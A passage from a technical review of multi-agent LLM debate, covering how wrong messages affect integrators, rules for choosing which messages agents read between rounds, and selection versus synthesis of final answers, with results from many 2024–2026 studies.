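| Omni-MATH-2 | 55.0% | 46.3% |
| LAB-Bench | 12.7% | 11.0% |

The main comparison left out LAB-Bench by design. On the other four benchmarks, the error rate fell from 52.0% to 32.5%, and the share of wrong messages whose own reasoning reached the right answer fell from 9.6% to 1.7%. The drop was by far the largest on SciBench, the benchmark that the cautious version of the fresh test depends on. Some of the evidence that errors can be useful may therefore come from mistakes that a different prompt would have prevented.

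The researchers did not run the integrator on the new messages, so nobody knows how often the remaining errors would help. A designer should have agents reason before they answer, and test the value of wrong messages only after that.

### Five messages compared with none

Gemma's integrator was no more accurate with five messages than a single Gemma agent working alone (a difference of −0.30 points, interval −2.10 to 1.60). In a larger archive of runs, five messages helped gpt-oss by 1.67 points. The single agent had a different prompt, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the messages. They still show that a pool can contain helpful messages without improving accuracy overall.

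This is possible because removal compares a pool with a slightly smaller pool. Suppose the integrator solves the tank problem in 80% of runs with no messages, in 10% with only A's and B's, and in 60% with all three. C's message has a value of +0.5, mainly because it undoes damage from the other two, and the integrator would still do best with no messages.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, four wrong solutions to a competition maths problem and asked for a new answer. It was right 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it solved the problem afresh. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, so misleading content was not the only cause. The model wrote about 1,700 tokens when it had solutions to read and 8,300 when it had none, which suggests that it did less of its own work. The main result depends on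 about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and on solutions cut off at their first answer.

In two other experiments, agents rarely recovered when every answer was wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had a Qwen3-4B agent with a wrong answer read the full reasoning of another agent that was also wrong. The first agent then reached the right answer in 0.3% to 1.4% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 1.5% to 2.5% when it reconsidered without a message. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) tested a method that compares three lines of reasoning and writes a new answer. With a Qwen model, the method corrected 60 of 442 wrong votes when one of the three answers was right, but only 3 of 864 when none was.

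Gemma's all-wrong pools came from easier problems. A single Gemma agent could solve about 65% of them, and the integrator often got the answer right whichever message was removed. The integrator also had no earlier answer of its own to stick to. When an integrator produces a right answer from an all-wrong pool, it may have solved the problem itself. Designers can check this by running the integrator without any messages before crediting the messages for the result.

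### How a wrong message helps

The integrator borrows numbers and formulas from wrong messages, but borrowing alone can't explain which messages help. Yang and colleagues looked for distinctive intermediate results that appeared in both a wrong message and the integrator's answer. These became more common when the message was present, by 12.4 points for helpful messages and 12.5 for harmful ones. This check covered only the 34% of wrong messages that contained something distinctive enough to match.

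A harmful message made the integrator 16.8 points more likely to give that message's wrong answer, while a helpful message made the integrator 9.0 points less likely to give that message's wrong answer. Part of this difference is automatic, because an integrator that adopts a wrong answer is bound to be wrong.

The researchers also replaced the answer, the reasoning or both with neutral text in 301 messages. If reasoning helped mainly in combination with its answer, their combined effect should have been larger than the sum of their separate effects. On olympiad maths the combined effect was smaller than that sum, and on the entrance exam questions the result was unclear.

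*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) found that models solved maths problems better after seeing examples with wrong answers next to right ones, even without explanations. The models may have learned by comparing the two, which isn't possible when every answer in the pool is wrong.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied pairs of agents in which one sent a draft answer to another that had its own source documents. When the model Kimi K2.6 sent wrong answers to 87 questions that required several facts, the receiving agent's score rose by 10.5 points on average. It gained 19.1 points on the 69 questions it could not answer alone and lost 22.8 points on the 18 it could. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, since a score of zero can only rise. But in 19 of the 22 cases where the message helped, the right answer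 appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, even though Kimi concluded something else. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, few of the helpful messages contained the reference answer.

Wrong drafts from a weaker model had no such benefit. GPT-4o-mini sent 92 wrong database queries, which spoiled 11 answers and improved none. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases across several models in which a message had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 77 of them, the receiver had copied the sender's answer.

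Farmanfarmaian found no measurable improvement from hiding the proposed answer in the all-wrong sets while keeping the reasoning. Agents may still have copied the wrong answer, because it often appeared in the reasoning too.

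## Choosing which messages agents read in the next round

A retention rule is a filter that decides which messages the debating agents read between rounds. Unlike an integrator, each agent already has an answer when it reads, and what it writes afterwards goes into the next pool of messages, so a misleading message can cause errors more than once. The rule can pass on every message, limit whose messages each agent reads, or choose messages by confidence, by how much they differ, or by how the reader reacts to them.

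### What repeated messages do

Passing on everything includes passing on the repeats. In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed how repeats affect a reader. Like Hu and colleagues later, they assume that the reader infers a latent concept, meaning an understanding of the task. The weight it gives to a concept θ is proportional to

P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the messages. Each message multiplies the weight, so repeats add up quickly. In the tank example, C's explanation was nine times as likely under the true concept, and each short message for 160 was twice as likely under the false one. Starting from even odds, a reader who sees C's message and one message for 160 has odds of 4.5 to 1 for the truth. With three messages for 160 the odds are 9 to 8, and with four they are 9 to 16. The fourth message changes the reader's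 mind without adding any new reasoning.

Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar messages grows, a single concept comes to determine what the reader writes. They also show that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Their model counts every repeat as new evidence, so it overstates the effect of repeats if readers can recognise them.

### Limiting who reads whom

A fixed sparse network reduces repetition without filtering messages by content. Nguyen and colleagues ran ordinary debates among four agents with full and sparse networks. The sparse network changed average accuracy by +1.1, +4.5, −1.9 and +0.3 points, depending on the model. The accuracy of plain voting, which uses no network, differed by up to 2.5 points between the same two sets of runs, so only the 4.5-point gain exceeds the variation between runs.

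Sparse networks may help more in larger groups. Meng and colleagues compared three ways of connecting Qwen3-8B agents. With three agents, accuracy was 73.3% in a fully connected network, where every agent reads every other agent, 67.2% in a ring, and 69.0% in a star, where all messages pass through one central agent. With five agents, accuracy in the fully connected network fell to 51.6%, below the ring (58.3%) and the star (57.0%).

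Some systems rebuild the network as the debate goes on. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, give each possible connection from agent i to agent j a weight:

W = C × R × I / S

C estimates agent i's ability from its size and training data, and R is its average stated confidence so far. I measures how much the two agents' texts have differed, and S counts the exchanges that agent i could have had but didn't. Agent j reads only the agents whose weight is at least average. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had these average scores over eight benchmarks:

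| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 60.5 |
| Sparse, without a scoring rule | 62.7 |
| Sparse, chosen by the agents' own confidence | 62.1 |
| Sparse, chosen by C and R only | 66.7 |
| Sparse, chosen by the full formula | 69.4 |

Choosing messages by confidence alone did no better than using a sparse network without a scoring rule. The full formula did best, but as printed it needs a fix because S is zero in the first round and the formula divides by it. S also grows when other agents don't read an agent's messages, which lowers that agent's weight, so an agent excluded early tends to stay excluded.

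Other methods learn which connections to keep. According to *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026), GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and AgentDropout train one number for each connection. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) chooses connections during the debate, based partly on each agent's past reliability. Random connections are worth trying before building either kind, because in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), agents that read randomly drawn, distinct peers averaged 76.9% over five benchmarks without any learned network.

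### Keeping the most confident messages

In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose hiding messages that are probably wrong. In one version of their method, MAD-M2, the agents judge each message themselves. In the other, a program keeps the messages with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model's token probabilities. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) compared the two versions and found that neither was consistently better across models and tasks.

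The theoretical case for MAD-M2 is weak. Tian and colleagues assume that an agent that reads N wrong messages answers correctly with probability e^(−αN), where α measures how easily errors mislead it. If α is 0.3, the agent is right 74% of the time after one wrong message, 55% after two and 41% after three. Under this assumption, removing a wrong message always helps, whatever reasoning it contains, so no wrong message can be useful, as the one with the formula was in the rolling problem. The assumption also implies that an agent that reads only one right message always answers correctly, which is not true of real agents.

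### Removing repetition

Estornell and Liu proposed three remedies for repetition and shared misconceptions:

- **Diversity pruning** keeps the k messages that differ most from each other.
- **Quality pruning** keeps the k messages closest in meaning to the question.
- **Misconception refutation** has a model list the errors in a message and then correct it with as few changes as possible.

The two pruning rules compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The complete method halves the stored messages by quality pruning, reduces them to one per agent by diversity pruning, and then corrects those that remain. Averaging the results over four models and four benchmarks gives:

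| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 58.9 |
| Diversity pruning alone | 56.2 |
| Quality pruning alone | 57.3 |
| Misconception refutation alone | 60.9 |
| All three | 62.5 |

Diversity pruning alone did worse than ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the improvement came from correcting messages, which goes beyond filtering them.

Estornell and Liu prove that diversity pruning makes a shared misconception less likely to win, but the theorem assumes that at least half the agents hold the misconception. When the majority is right, the same rule favours messages from the agents that are wrong. Embeddings also work badly on arithmetic, because the two versions of C's message, ending in 162 and 172, would have almost identical embeddings.

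### Keeping disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues' Diversity-Aware Retention (DAR) has a language model choose the messages instead. Suppose agents 1 and 2 answer A, and agent 3 answers B. One round works like this:

1. The program calculates an uncertainty score for each message, the average of −log p over its answer tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A lower score means that the model was surer.
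2. It records the majority answer, A.
3. A filter model reads the three messages and the majority answer. Its prompt asks for the agents whose opinions differ most from each other and from the majority. It returns only their numbers, in this case 3.
4. The program passes on agent 3's message word for word, along with its uncertainty score and a line giving the majority answer. If the filter selects no one, the program passes on everything.
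5. The agents answer again. After the last round, the system takes a majority vote.

In Nguyen and colleagues' example, agents 1 and 2 read the message for B, but agent 3 reads all three messages because B is not new to it. Counting each agent's own message, A's share of what the agents read falls from six of nine messages to four of seven. The published pseudocode is simpler and selects the same messages for every agent. It also determines the majority from only the retained messages, so B could appear as the majority answer after the filter has removed both messages for A. An implementation should count the votes before filtering.

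The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six tasks, with four copies of each model:

| Model | Keep everything | Keep the most confident half (MAD-M2) | Plain vote | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The confidence filter beat keeping every message for only one of the four models, Qwen2.5-3B. DAR had the highest average with all four, but its lead over voting is less certain because the table uses the better result from one or two rounds of debate for each task. Picking the better result requires the answer key, and a designer has to fix the number of rounds in advance. With Falcon, DAR averages 72.6% after one round and 73.2% after two, no better than the vote's 73.3%. With Qwen2.5-3B, it beats the vote after one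 round (63.9%) but not after two (60.5%). DAR still beats keeping every message after two rounds, by 3.1 points with Falcon and 8.7 with Qwen2.5-3B.

The number of agents matters too. With two agents and one round, the confidence filter beat keeping all messages for three of the four models. It beat DAR for two of the four, including Falcon, where it averaged 70.3% and DAR averaged 64.3%. The table is therefore weak evidence against confidence filters in general.

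### Separating the filter from the added cues

DAR shows agents fewer messages and also gives them uncertainty scores and the last majority answer. Averaged over the four models, the full method raised accuracy by 4.3 points over ordinary debate, while adding only the uncertainty scores raised it by 0.1 points and adding only the majority answer raised it by 0.7.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DAR on arithmetic and formal logic, using the two Qwen models. These are averages of the four results:

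| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 45.6 |
| Keep the most certain messages | 54.6 |
| Keep the most similar messages | 54.8 |
| DAR with a hard distinct-answer filter | 55.0 |
| DAR without the majority answer | 56.1 |
| DAR without uncertainty scores | 57.5 |
| Full DAR | 58.5 |

The hard filter is a program that drops a message if its final answer matches that of another message. It scored 3.5 points below the language-model filter. A program can treat two forms of the same number as different answers, and it discards a message with different reasoning whenever the answer matches.

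Keeping the most similar messages, the opposite of DAR's rule, also beat ordinary debate by about 9 points. Much of the gain in this table comes from Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic, where ordinary debate scored only 46.3%. A vote without debate scored 73.0%, and every filtered version scored at least as high. The filters may have helped mainly by preventing ordinary debate from making this model's answers worse.

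Keeping messages that disagreed was still 3.7 points better than keeping similar ones. But the differences between filters are small given that the tests had 100 arithmetic and 126 logic questions. Two comparisons are also missing, one that gives agents both cues and all the messages, and one that keeps as many messages as DAR but chooses them at random.

With four agents, DAR also kept most messages, an average of 3.7 or 3.8 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.7 or 3.1 with Qwen2.5-3B. Debates took about 9% longer on average because the filter has to process every message first. It is better for the filter to return only message numbers, as DAR's does. When Nguyen and colleagues had it copy out the messages instead, the smaller model's arithmetic score fell to 57.0%, below its score in ordinary debate.

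### Learning from the reader's response

Meng and colleagues' Circuit-Guided Deliberation (CGD) is the selector based on the reader's internal activations. It scores whole combinations of messages, so it can use two messages that help only when read together. With two messages available, it works as follows:

1. The receiving agent reads four versions of the prompt: with no messages, with either one, and with both. It does not answer yet.
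2. For each version, a program records the agent's activations at six layers and condenses them into 64 numbers.
3. The program subtracts the numbers for the version without messages. It multiplies the differences by a similar summary of the senders' activations, adds information about the text, and calculates a weighted sum. This sum is the combination's score S. The version without messages always scores zero.
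4. The receiver answers using the combination with the highest score.

To learn the weights, the receiver answers each training question with every combination. V is 1 if the messages turn a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if they do the reverse and 0 otherwise. It resembles trajectory value, but compares a combination with no messages at all. Whenever combination a has a higher V than combination b, training reduces the penalty

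(V(a) − V(b)) · log(1 + e^(S(b) − S(a)))

by raising a's score relative to b's.

One of the school maths problems is about bees leaving and returning to a hive, and the answer is 75. One sender forgets to subtract the bees that have already returned. The other leaves later departures out of its final calculation. Suppose that 30 bees leave, 15 return and another 60 leave, so that 30 − 15 + 60 = 75 are still out. The first sender's error would give 90 and the second's would give 15, but each message contains the step that the other sender gets wrong.

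CGD passed on both messages, and the receiver correctly answered 75. The receiver answered incorrectly when it got only one of the messages or neither. A distinct-answer filter would also keep both messages if their answers differed, but it could not detect that the receiver needed both. This case shows that two wrong messages can complement each other, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

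On two-choice questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Messages passed on | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| Both | 85.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Chosen by CGD | 89.7 | 91.1 | 87.4 |

Compared with passing on both, CGD corrected 175 answers and made 58 correct ones wrong across the three models. But on school maths with Qwen3-8B, CGD and ordinary debate both scored 93.9%.

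CGD had much larger leads when the models had to write their own answers to the Wikipedia questions. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 61.5%, and the best competing method scored 30.8%. But Meng and colleagues limited the competitors to the number of tokens that CGD generated. Under that limit, ordinary debate with Gemma scored 7.2%, far below a single agent's 24.7%, so the limit probably cut many debates short. The token counts also leave out the extra text that CGD has to read to score the combinations.

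CGD requires access to the models' activations and a set of training questions with known answers. With a hosted model, a selector trained only on the message text may be the practical alternative. It scored 38.3% with Gemma and 56.7% with Qwen3-8B on the written answers, about 5 points below CGD in both cases.

### When keeping dissent spreads error

In the 2:1 splits that He and colleagues recorded, the outvoted agent was right only about a quarter of the time, so a rule that passes on only the dissenting message would usually show agents a wrong answer. The rule can still help if agents are much more likely to accept a dissenting answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

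Varied arguments for a wrong answer are especially persuasive. In a synthetic test, Meng and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B seven messages supporting a wrong answer when its own answer was right. The model switched to the wrong answer in 6% of cases when the messages were exact copies, 73% when they were rewordings and 95% when they presented different evidence. Estornell and Liu's theory fits the results for rewordings better than those for copies. A diversity filter could remove the exact copies, which had little effect, and keep the varied arguments that misled the model most often.

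In the same kind of test, the facts and reasoning in a message mattered more than its suggested answer. Agents reached 90.1% accuracy when messages contained only facts and reasoning, close to the 89.7% for complete messages, but only 52.2% when messages contained just the suggested answer. Facts and reasoning also caused most of the switches to wrong answers, so hiding the suggested answers would not stop dissenting messages from misleading agents.

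More rounds can increase both the benefit and the harm of debate. With three Gemma agents, a third round raised the share of wrong answers that the debate corrected from 17.8% to 43.5%, and the share of right answers that the debate made wrong from 1.5% to 21.5%.

When a filter keeps both sides of a disagreement, one misleading message can be enough to change the receiver's answer from right to wrong. In a question about where Frances Vane's husband died, one sender identified the right man and answered London. The other confused him with a different person and answered 1670. The receiver answered London after reading only the first message, but after reading both it answered 1864, the year the couple's son died, which came from its own documents.

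A more cautious rule would be to keep at least one message for each answer, including the majority's, and tell agents how many of them gave that answer. Agents could then compare the arguments without reading every repeat. This is only a reasonable guess until someone tests it on the task at hand.

### Comparing a rule with random retention

Any rule that drops messages shortens the prompt and breaks up a majority to some extent. Random retention does both too, so it is the right comparison for finding out whether the choice of messages matters. Yang and colleagues' tests with an integrator are a warning, since confidence, consensus and an LLM judge were all no better than random removal there. A designer can run the comparison like this:

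1. Store the agents' first messages on a set of questions with known answers, and start every version of the debate from these messages.
2. Apply the rule and record how many messages it keeps on each question.
3. On the same question, keep the same number at random. Choose random sets of about the same total length, and repeat the debate with several of them.
4. Give both versions the same prompts, cues, number of rounds and final vote. Fix the number of rounds before seeing any results.
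5. Add the cost of running the filter. In a separate comparison, let the random version spend that amount on additional first answers.

Steps 3 and 4 show whether the rule chooses better messages than chance. Step 5 shows whether the improvement is worth its cost.

Random retention has to keep as many messages as the rule does on each question, because a rule may keep everything on easy questions and one message on hard ones. When the rule keeps everything, both methods keep the same messages, so those questions can't show a difference between them. Even when the rule keeps three of four messages, a random draw picks the same three a quarter of the time. Evaluating a rule that rarely drops anything therefore requires a large test set. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of questions, the measured difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points with 100 questions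 and 2 points with 1,000.

Useful comparisons also include the opposite rule, such as keeping the most similar messages, and a version in which agents reconsider without reading any messages. If the original rule beats keeping random messages but not a plain vote on the first answers with the same compute, the designer should use the vote.

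## Forming the final answer by selection or synthesis

After the last round, the system has to turn the remaining messages into one answer. It can select one of the proposed answers by vote, by confidence score or with a judge. In synthesis, an integrator writes a new answer from the messages.

Suppose someone also adds 30 litres to the tank on Wednesday. Agent A wrongly adds the two losses, gets 160 litres, and adds 30 to reach 190. Agent B correctly finds that 162 litres remain after Tuesday but forgets the refill. The right answer is 192, but selection can only return 190 or 162. An integrator can add A's refill to B's 162 and get 192, but it can also combine the two mistakes and get 160.

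Selection can be right only on questions where at least one agent is right. Synthesis can produce a correct answer that no agent gave, but the integrator can also get a question wrong when every agent got it right, which can't happen with selection.

### Mixture-of-Agents

Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 design, made synthesis the central step. Several "proposer" models first answer the question. In each later layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. After the last layer, an aggregator writes the final answer. With three proposers and three layers, this takes ten model calls, including the aggregator's.

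The original Mixture-of-Agents combined answers from different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model scored 6.6% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions, and 3.8% higher on average across other benchmarks. It also compared synthesis with a form of selection in which the model picks the most consistent of its own answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, synthesis scored 65.7 and selection scored 60.2.

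Synthesis has a smaller advantage on questions with definite answers. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Mixture-of-Agents with a majority vote, giving each method 12 generations from the same four small open models. Mixture-of-Agents averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks and the vote 69.0%, a gap within the variation between runs. Mixture-of-Agents also used twice as many tokens (31,600 per question against 15,800), because its later layers read the earlier answers.

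The average combines very different results across tasks. Mixture-of-Agents led by 5 to 6 points on graduate-level science, clinical cases and murder mysteries, but trailed by 4.9 points on stories where the model must work out where someone would look for an object. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that the models may have converged on a shared error on these stories.

### Correcting a unanimous answer

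When all agents give the same answer, selection can only return that answer. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus* that an integrator reading the agents' complete reasoning can still correct some unanimous mistakes, and that its corrections consistently outweigh the errors it introduces.

Fadnavis and colleagues' system rewords the question in several ways that preserve its meaning and has one model solve each version. Rewording did not make the errors any less correlated, so it did not raise the maximum accuracy that voting could reach. It did vary the reasoning, and they attribute the system's gain to correct intermediate steps that a vote would discard. They also prove that a refinement step anchored to the majority answer does not lower accuracy. The system scored 73.2% on GPQA and 91.1% on 90 competition maths problems, and the single model with reworded questions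 did better than pools of different models.

The integrator runs on every question, even when the agents agree, so the system never saves computation on easy questions. Running it on unanimous answers also improves accuracy only if it very rarely makes right answers wrong. In the three-model debates described earlier, 15% of unanimous answers were wrong. At that rate, 1,000 unanimous answers include 150 wrong ones and 850 right ones. An integrator that corrects 10% of the wrong answers fixes 15, but it loses that gain if it makes 1.8% of the right ones wrong.

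As with all-wrong pools, correcting a unanimous error doesn't prove that the integrator combined anything from the agents' messages. Running the integrator without the messages would show how much its corrections depend on them.

In the blog post *The Aggregation Problem*, Fadnavis gives a theoretical reason to prefer synthesis. Arrow's theorem states that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Synthesis produces a new option instead of ranking the existing ones, so the theorem does not apply to it. This does not make the new answer more accurate, however. On a question with one right answer, a designer cares how often the method finds it, which Arrow's theorem does not address.

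### Training a model to combine solutions

Most integrators are ordinary models with a prompt. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AggLM specifically for this job. AggLM reads a problem and eight solutions, with a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct, and writes its own solution. In training, reinforcement learning rewards it only when its final answer is right.

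Results depend on the mix of easy training examples, where the majority is right, and hard ones, where it is wrong. The model gets little practice at recovering a correct minority answer if most examples are easy, but it seldom earns a reward if all of them are hard. Training only on hard examples gave an average score of 41.7% across four maths contests, compared with 41.5% for the untrained model and 43.0% for training on all the data. Adding one easy example for every two hard ones raised the score to 46.5%, and any ratio of easy to hard examples from 5% to 50% worked about as well.

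The table compares AggLM with other ways of using the same eight solutions. The figures are average accuracy in per cent over the four contests, and AggLM itself has 1.7 billion parameters in both columns:

| Method | Solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions from Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0 | 57.8 |
| Highest score from a 7B reward model | 37.6 | 57.8 |
| Majority vote | 42.4 | 65.3 |
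| Untrained integrator | 41.5 | 65.7 |
| AggLM | 46.5 | 68.9 |
| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7 | 74.1 |

Without training, synthesis was about as good as a vote. AggLM improved on the vote most when the leading answer had few supporters, and roughly matched it when the majority was large. On three of the four contests, AggLM with eight solutions beat a vote over 16 solutions.

It is less clear that AggLM learned to synthesise. In 11 of 12 combinations of contest and solution source, its accuracy stayed below the share of pools with at least one correct solution, so selection alone could explain those results. In the exception, one contest with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B without extended reasoning, AggLM scored 17.0%, while perfect selection would have scored 16.1%. With only 30 problems per contest, that difference is too small to be strong evidence of synthesis.

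In the same test, AggLM averaged 19.9% over all four contests when it read eight of these weaker solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, the model that AggLM started from, averages 33.0% when it reasons at length and works alone, so using the model to solve the problems afresh would have been better than giving it weak solutions to read.

### Keeping failed reasoning as a warning

Adding layers to Mixture-of-Agents eventually lowers its accuracy. In *ReM-MoA*, Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 59.6% with one layer to 62.7% with three, then fell to 55.6% with nine. They attribute the drop to accumulating errors, the loss of good reasoning from early layers, and agents reasoning more alike after reading the same text.

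ReM-MoA stores every message from every layer. A reviewer model compares the messages from each layer, scores them and explains each score. From the second layer on, the three agents read different selections:

- The first agent reads the best message so far and the worst.
- The second reads the two best.
- The third reads the two worst, as examples of what to avoid.

Each message comes with its score and the reviewer's explanation. With this memory, accuracy rose from 62.4% with one layer to 68.9% with three and 74.0% with nine. The best competing design reached 69.1% with nine.

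Ping and colleagues removed parts of the nine-layer system one at a time to see which mattered. Limiting agents to messages from the previous layer lowered performance by 4.3 points, giving all three agents the same selection lowered it by 2.5, and leaving out the explanations lowered it by 1.5. These results support keeping old messages and varying what agents read, but they do not establish that failed reasoning is useful, because none of the changes removed only the low-ranked messages.

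Nine layers take 37 calls per question: 27 by the agents, nine by the reviewer and one by the aggregator. A useful comparison is a vote over 37 independent answers. Three layers take 13 calls and provide more than half of the improvement.

### When picking the best answer works better

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that mixed teams help only if the system is good enough at choosing between their answers. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the average quality of its best answer, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

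Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M

If B is the quality of the strongest model working alone, the team beats it only when s exceeds

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the strongest model scores 70 alone, and a mixed team's answers average 60, with the best scoring 85. Choosing among the team's answers at random gives 60 on average, a selector with a skill of 0.4 gives 70, and one with a skill of 0.8 gives 80. The team therefore matches the strongest model when the selector's skill reaches s* = (70 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues call this threshold the selection bottleneck, and it was about 0.57 for their own teams in a pilot study.

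They then ran five combinations of team and method on 42 open-ended tasks, including code design, policy questions and summaries. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, where 0.50 means equal quality. The original judges also chose the answers in the rows marked "judges choose". The independent judges only graded:

| Team | Final step | Original judges | Independent judges |
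|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote for an answer | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet writes a synthesis | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges choose | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Much of the judges' success came from grading their own choices, but they still did better than synthesis when others graded. The last row is surprising because Haiku is much weaker than the model it replaced. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned that comparison and treat it as exploratory.

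The result for synthesis is harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet wrote every synthesis, and these were compared with an answer by Opus, a stronger model from the same company. Some of the loss may come from having a weaker model rewrite stronger models' work, and a test with Opus as the integrator would settle this. The formula can't answer this question because it assumes that synthesis has a skill of about zero. It also can't represent a new answer that is better than every candidate, like 192 in the tank example.

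For an essay or a design with no single right answer, the experiment does support using an integrator at least as capable as the agents whose work it rewrites, because one coherent draft can be better than a blend of three.

### What a merged answer leaves out

Synthesis also filters messages, because the integrator decides what to include, and it usually leaves no record of what it dropped. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three agents preparing to deploy software. One passes on the name of a verified container image (a packaged copy of the software). Another, working from different information, names a different image. The third merges their messages into a valid, complete deployment plan that omits the verified image, so a check for completeness would not detect the omission.

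To measure such losses, Mazumder and colleagues planted a unique string, such as the name of a data source, in one agent's input and searched for it in later messages. When one agent merged messages from several others, the string disappeared 1.6 to 5.0 times as often per step as in a simple chain, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, it travelled on average only halfway to the end in merging designs. It nearly always survived when every agent could read all the others' messages directly.

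The search requires an exact match, so a paraphrase counts as a loss. The tasks also differed between designs, because each task was written for a particular arrangement of agents. Even so, the merging designs did worst with all four models.

An integrator may also side with the majority without counting votes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which a minority of the agents correctly saw enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, but the synthesis kept the reading of two agents that had called them normal. In the same audit, bias towards authoritative views rose from 35% of first-round syntheses to 63% of second-round ones.

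A smooth summary can hide that agents disagreed. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that, to make a summary coherent, a model may replace a conflict with vague wording that no agent would have endorsed. The paper proposes requiring a source among the agents' messages for each claim in the synthesis, and publishing a report of the disagreement when a claim has no such source.

The prompt can also help. *MAVEN* (2026) has the integrator list, in order, what all drafts agree on, where they contradict each other, and what valuable information appears in only one draft before writing the final text. A reviewer can then compare that text with the lists.

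### Facts that only one agent has

In a hidden-profile task, agents hold facts that others lack, and the right answer becomes clear only when they combine those facts. Suppose three agents are choosing a pump for the tank. All three know that pump X is cheaper and quieter than pump Y. Only A knows that X's seals fail in hot water, and only B knows that the tank will hold hot water. Each agent alone would choose X, although the facts together favour Y.

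A vote returns X, and a consensus rule stops the debate before anyone mentions the seals. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that more samples from the same agents can't help either, because asking C again won't reveal what only A knows.

Psychologists designed such tasks for people. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups discuss shared facts much more than facts only one member has, and that they find the right answer less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

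Language models also have difficulty pooling facts held by different agents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were distributed among their members, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse. The agents could combine facts once someone had disclosed them, but they failed to recognise that others might not know what they knew.

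Newer models can do much better when they know that the facts are spread out. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave four agents a staffing problem and one private fact each, and told them that every member held a fact. They exchanged messages for ten rounds, and the system took the median of their estimates. The models were three versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. A run succeeded if the median was within one worker of the right number for every role and the agents also agreed to within one worker:

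| What agents sent each other | Successful runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Estimates with explanations | 220 |
| Estimates alone | 8 |
| Estimates with a fixed sentence containing no facts | 0 |

For some roles, the right number was outside the range of the first estimates. Suppose the starting figure is 10 workers and each of four facts adds two, but each agent knows only one of them. Every agent first proposes 12, while the right answer is 18, so neither picking one of the first estimates nor averaging them could produce it. In principle, agents could have worked out each other's facts from the numbers, but they rarely did.

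With explanations, only 88 of the 240 runs had succeeded by the second round of the exchange, so stopping early would have lost most of the benefit.

A harder version had six agents, two descriptions of the same contract in different units, and a contract that was later cancelled. With explanations, the agents succeeded in only 92 of 240 runs. Claude Sonnet and Opus together succeeded in 78 of their 80 runs, and the other four models in 14 of 160. In another 72 runs, the median was correct but the agents still disagreed, so a system that waited for consensus would have rejected a correct answer.

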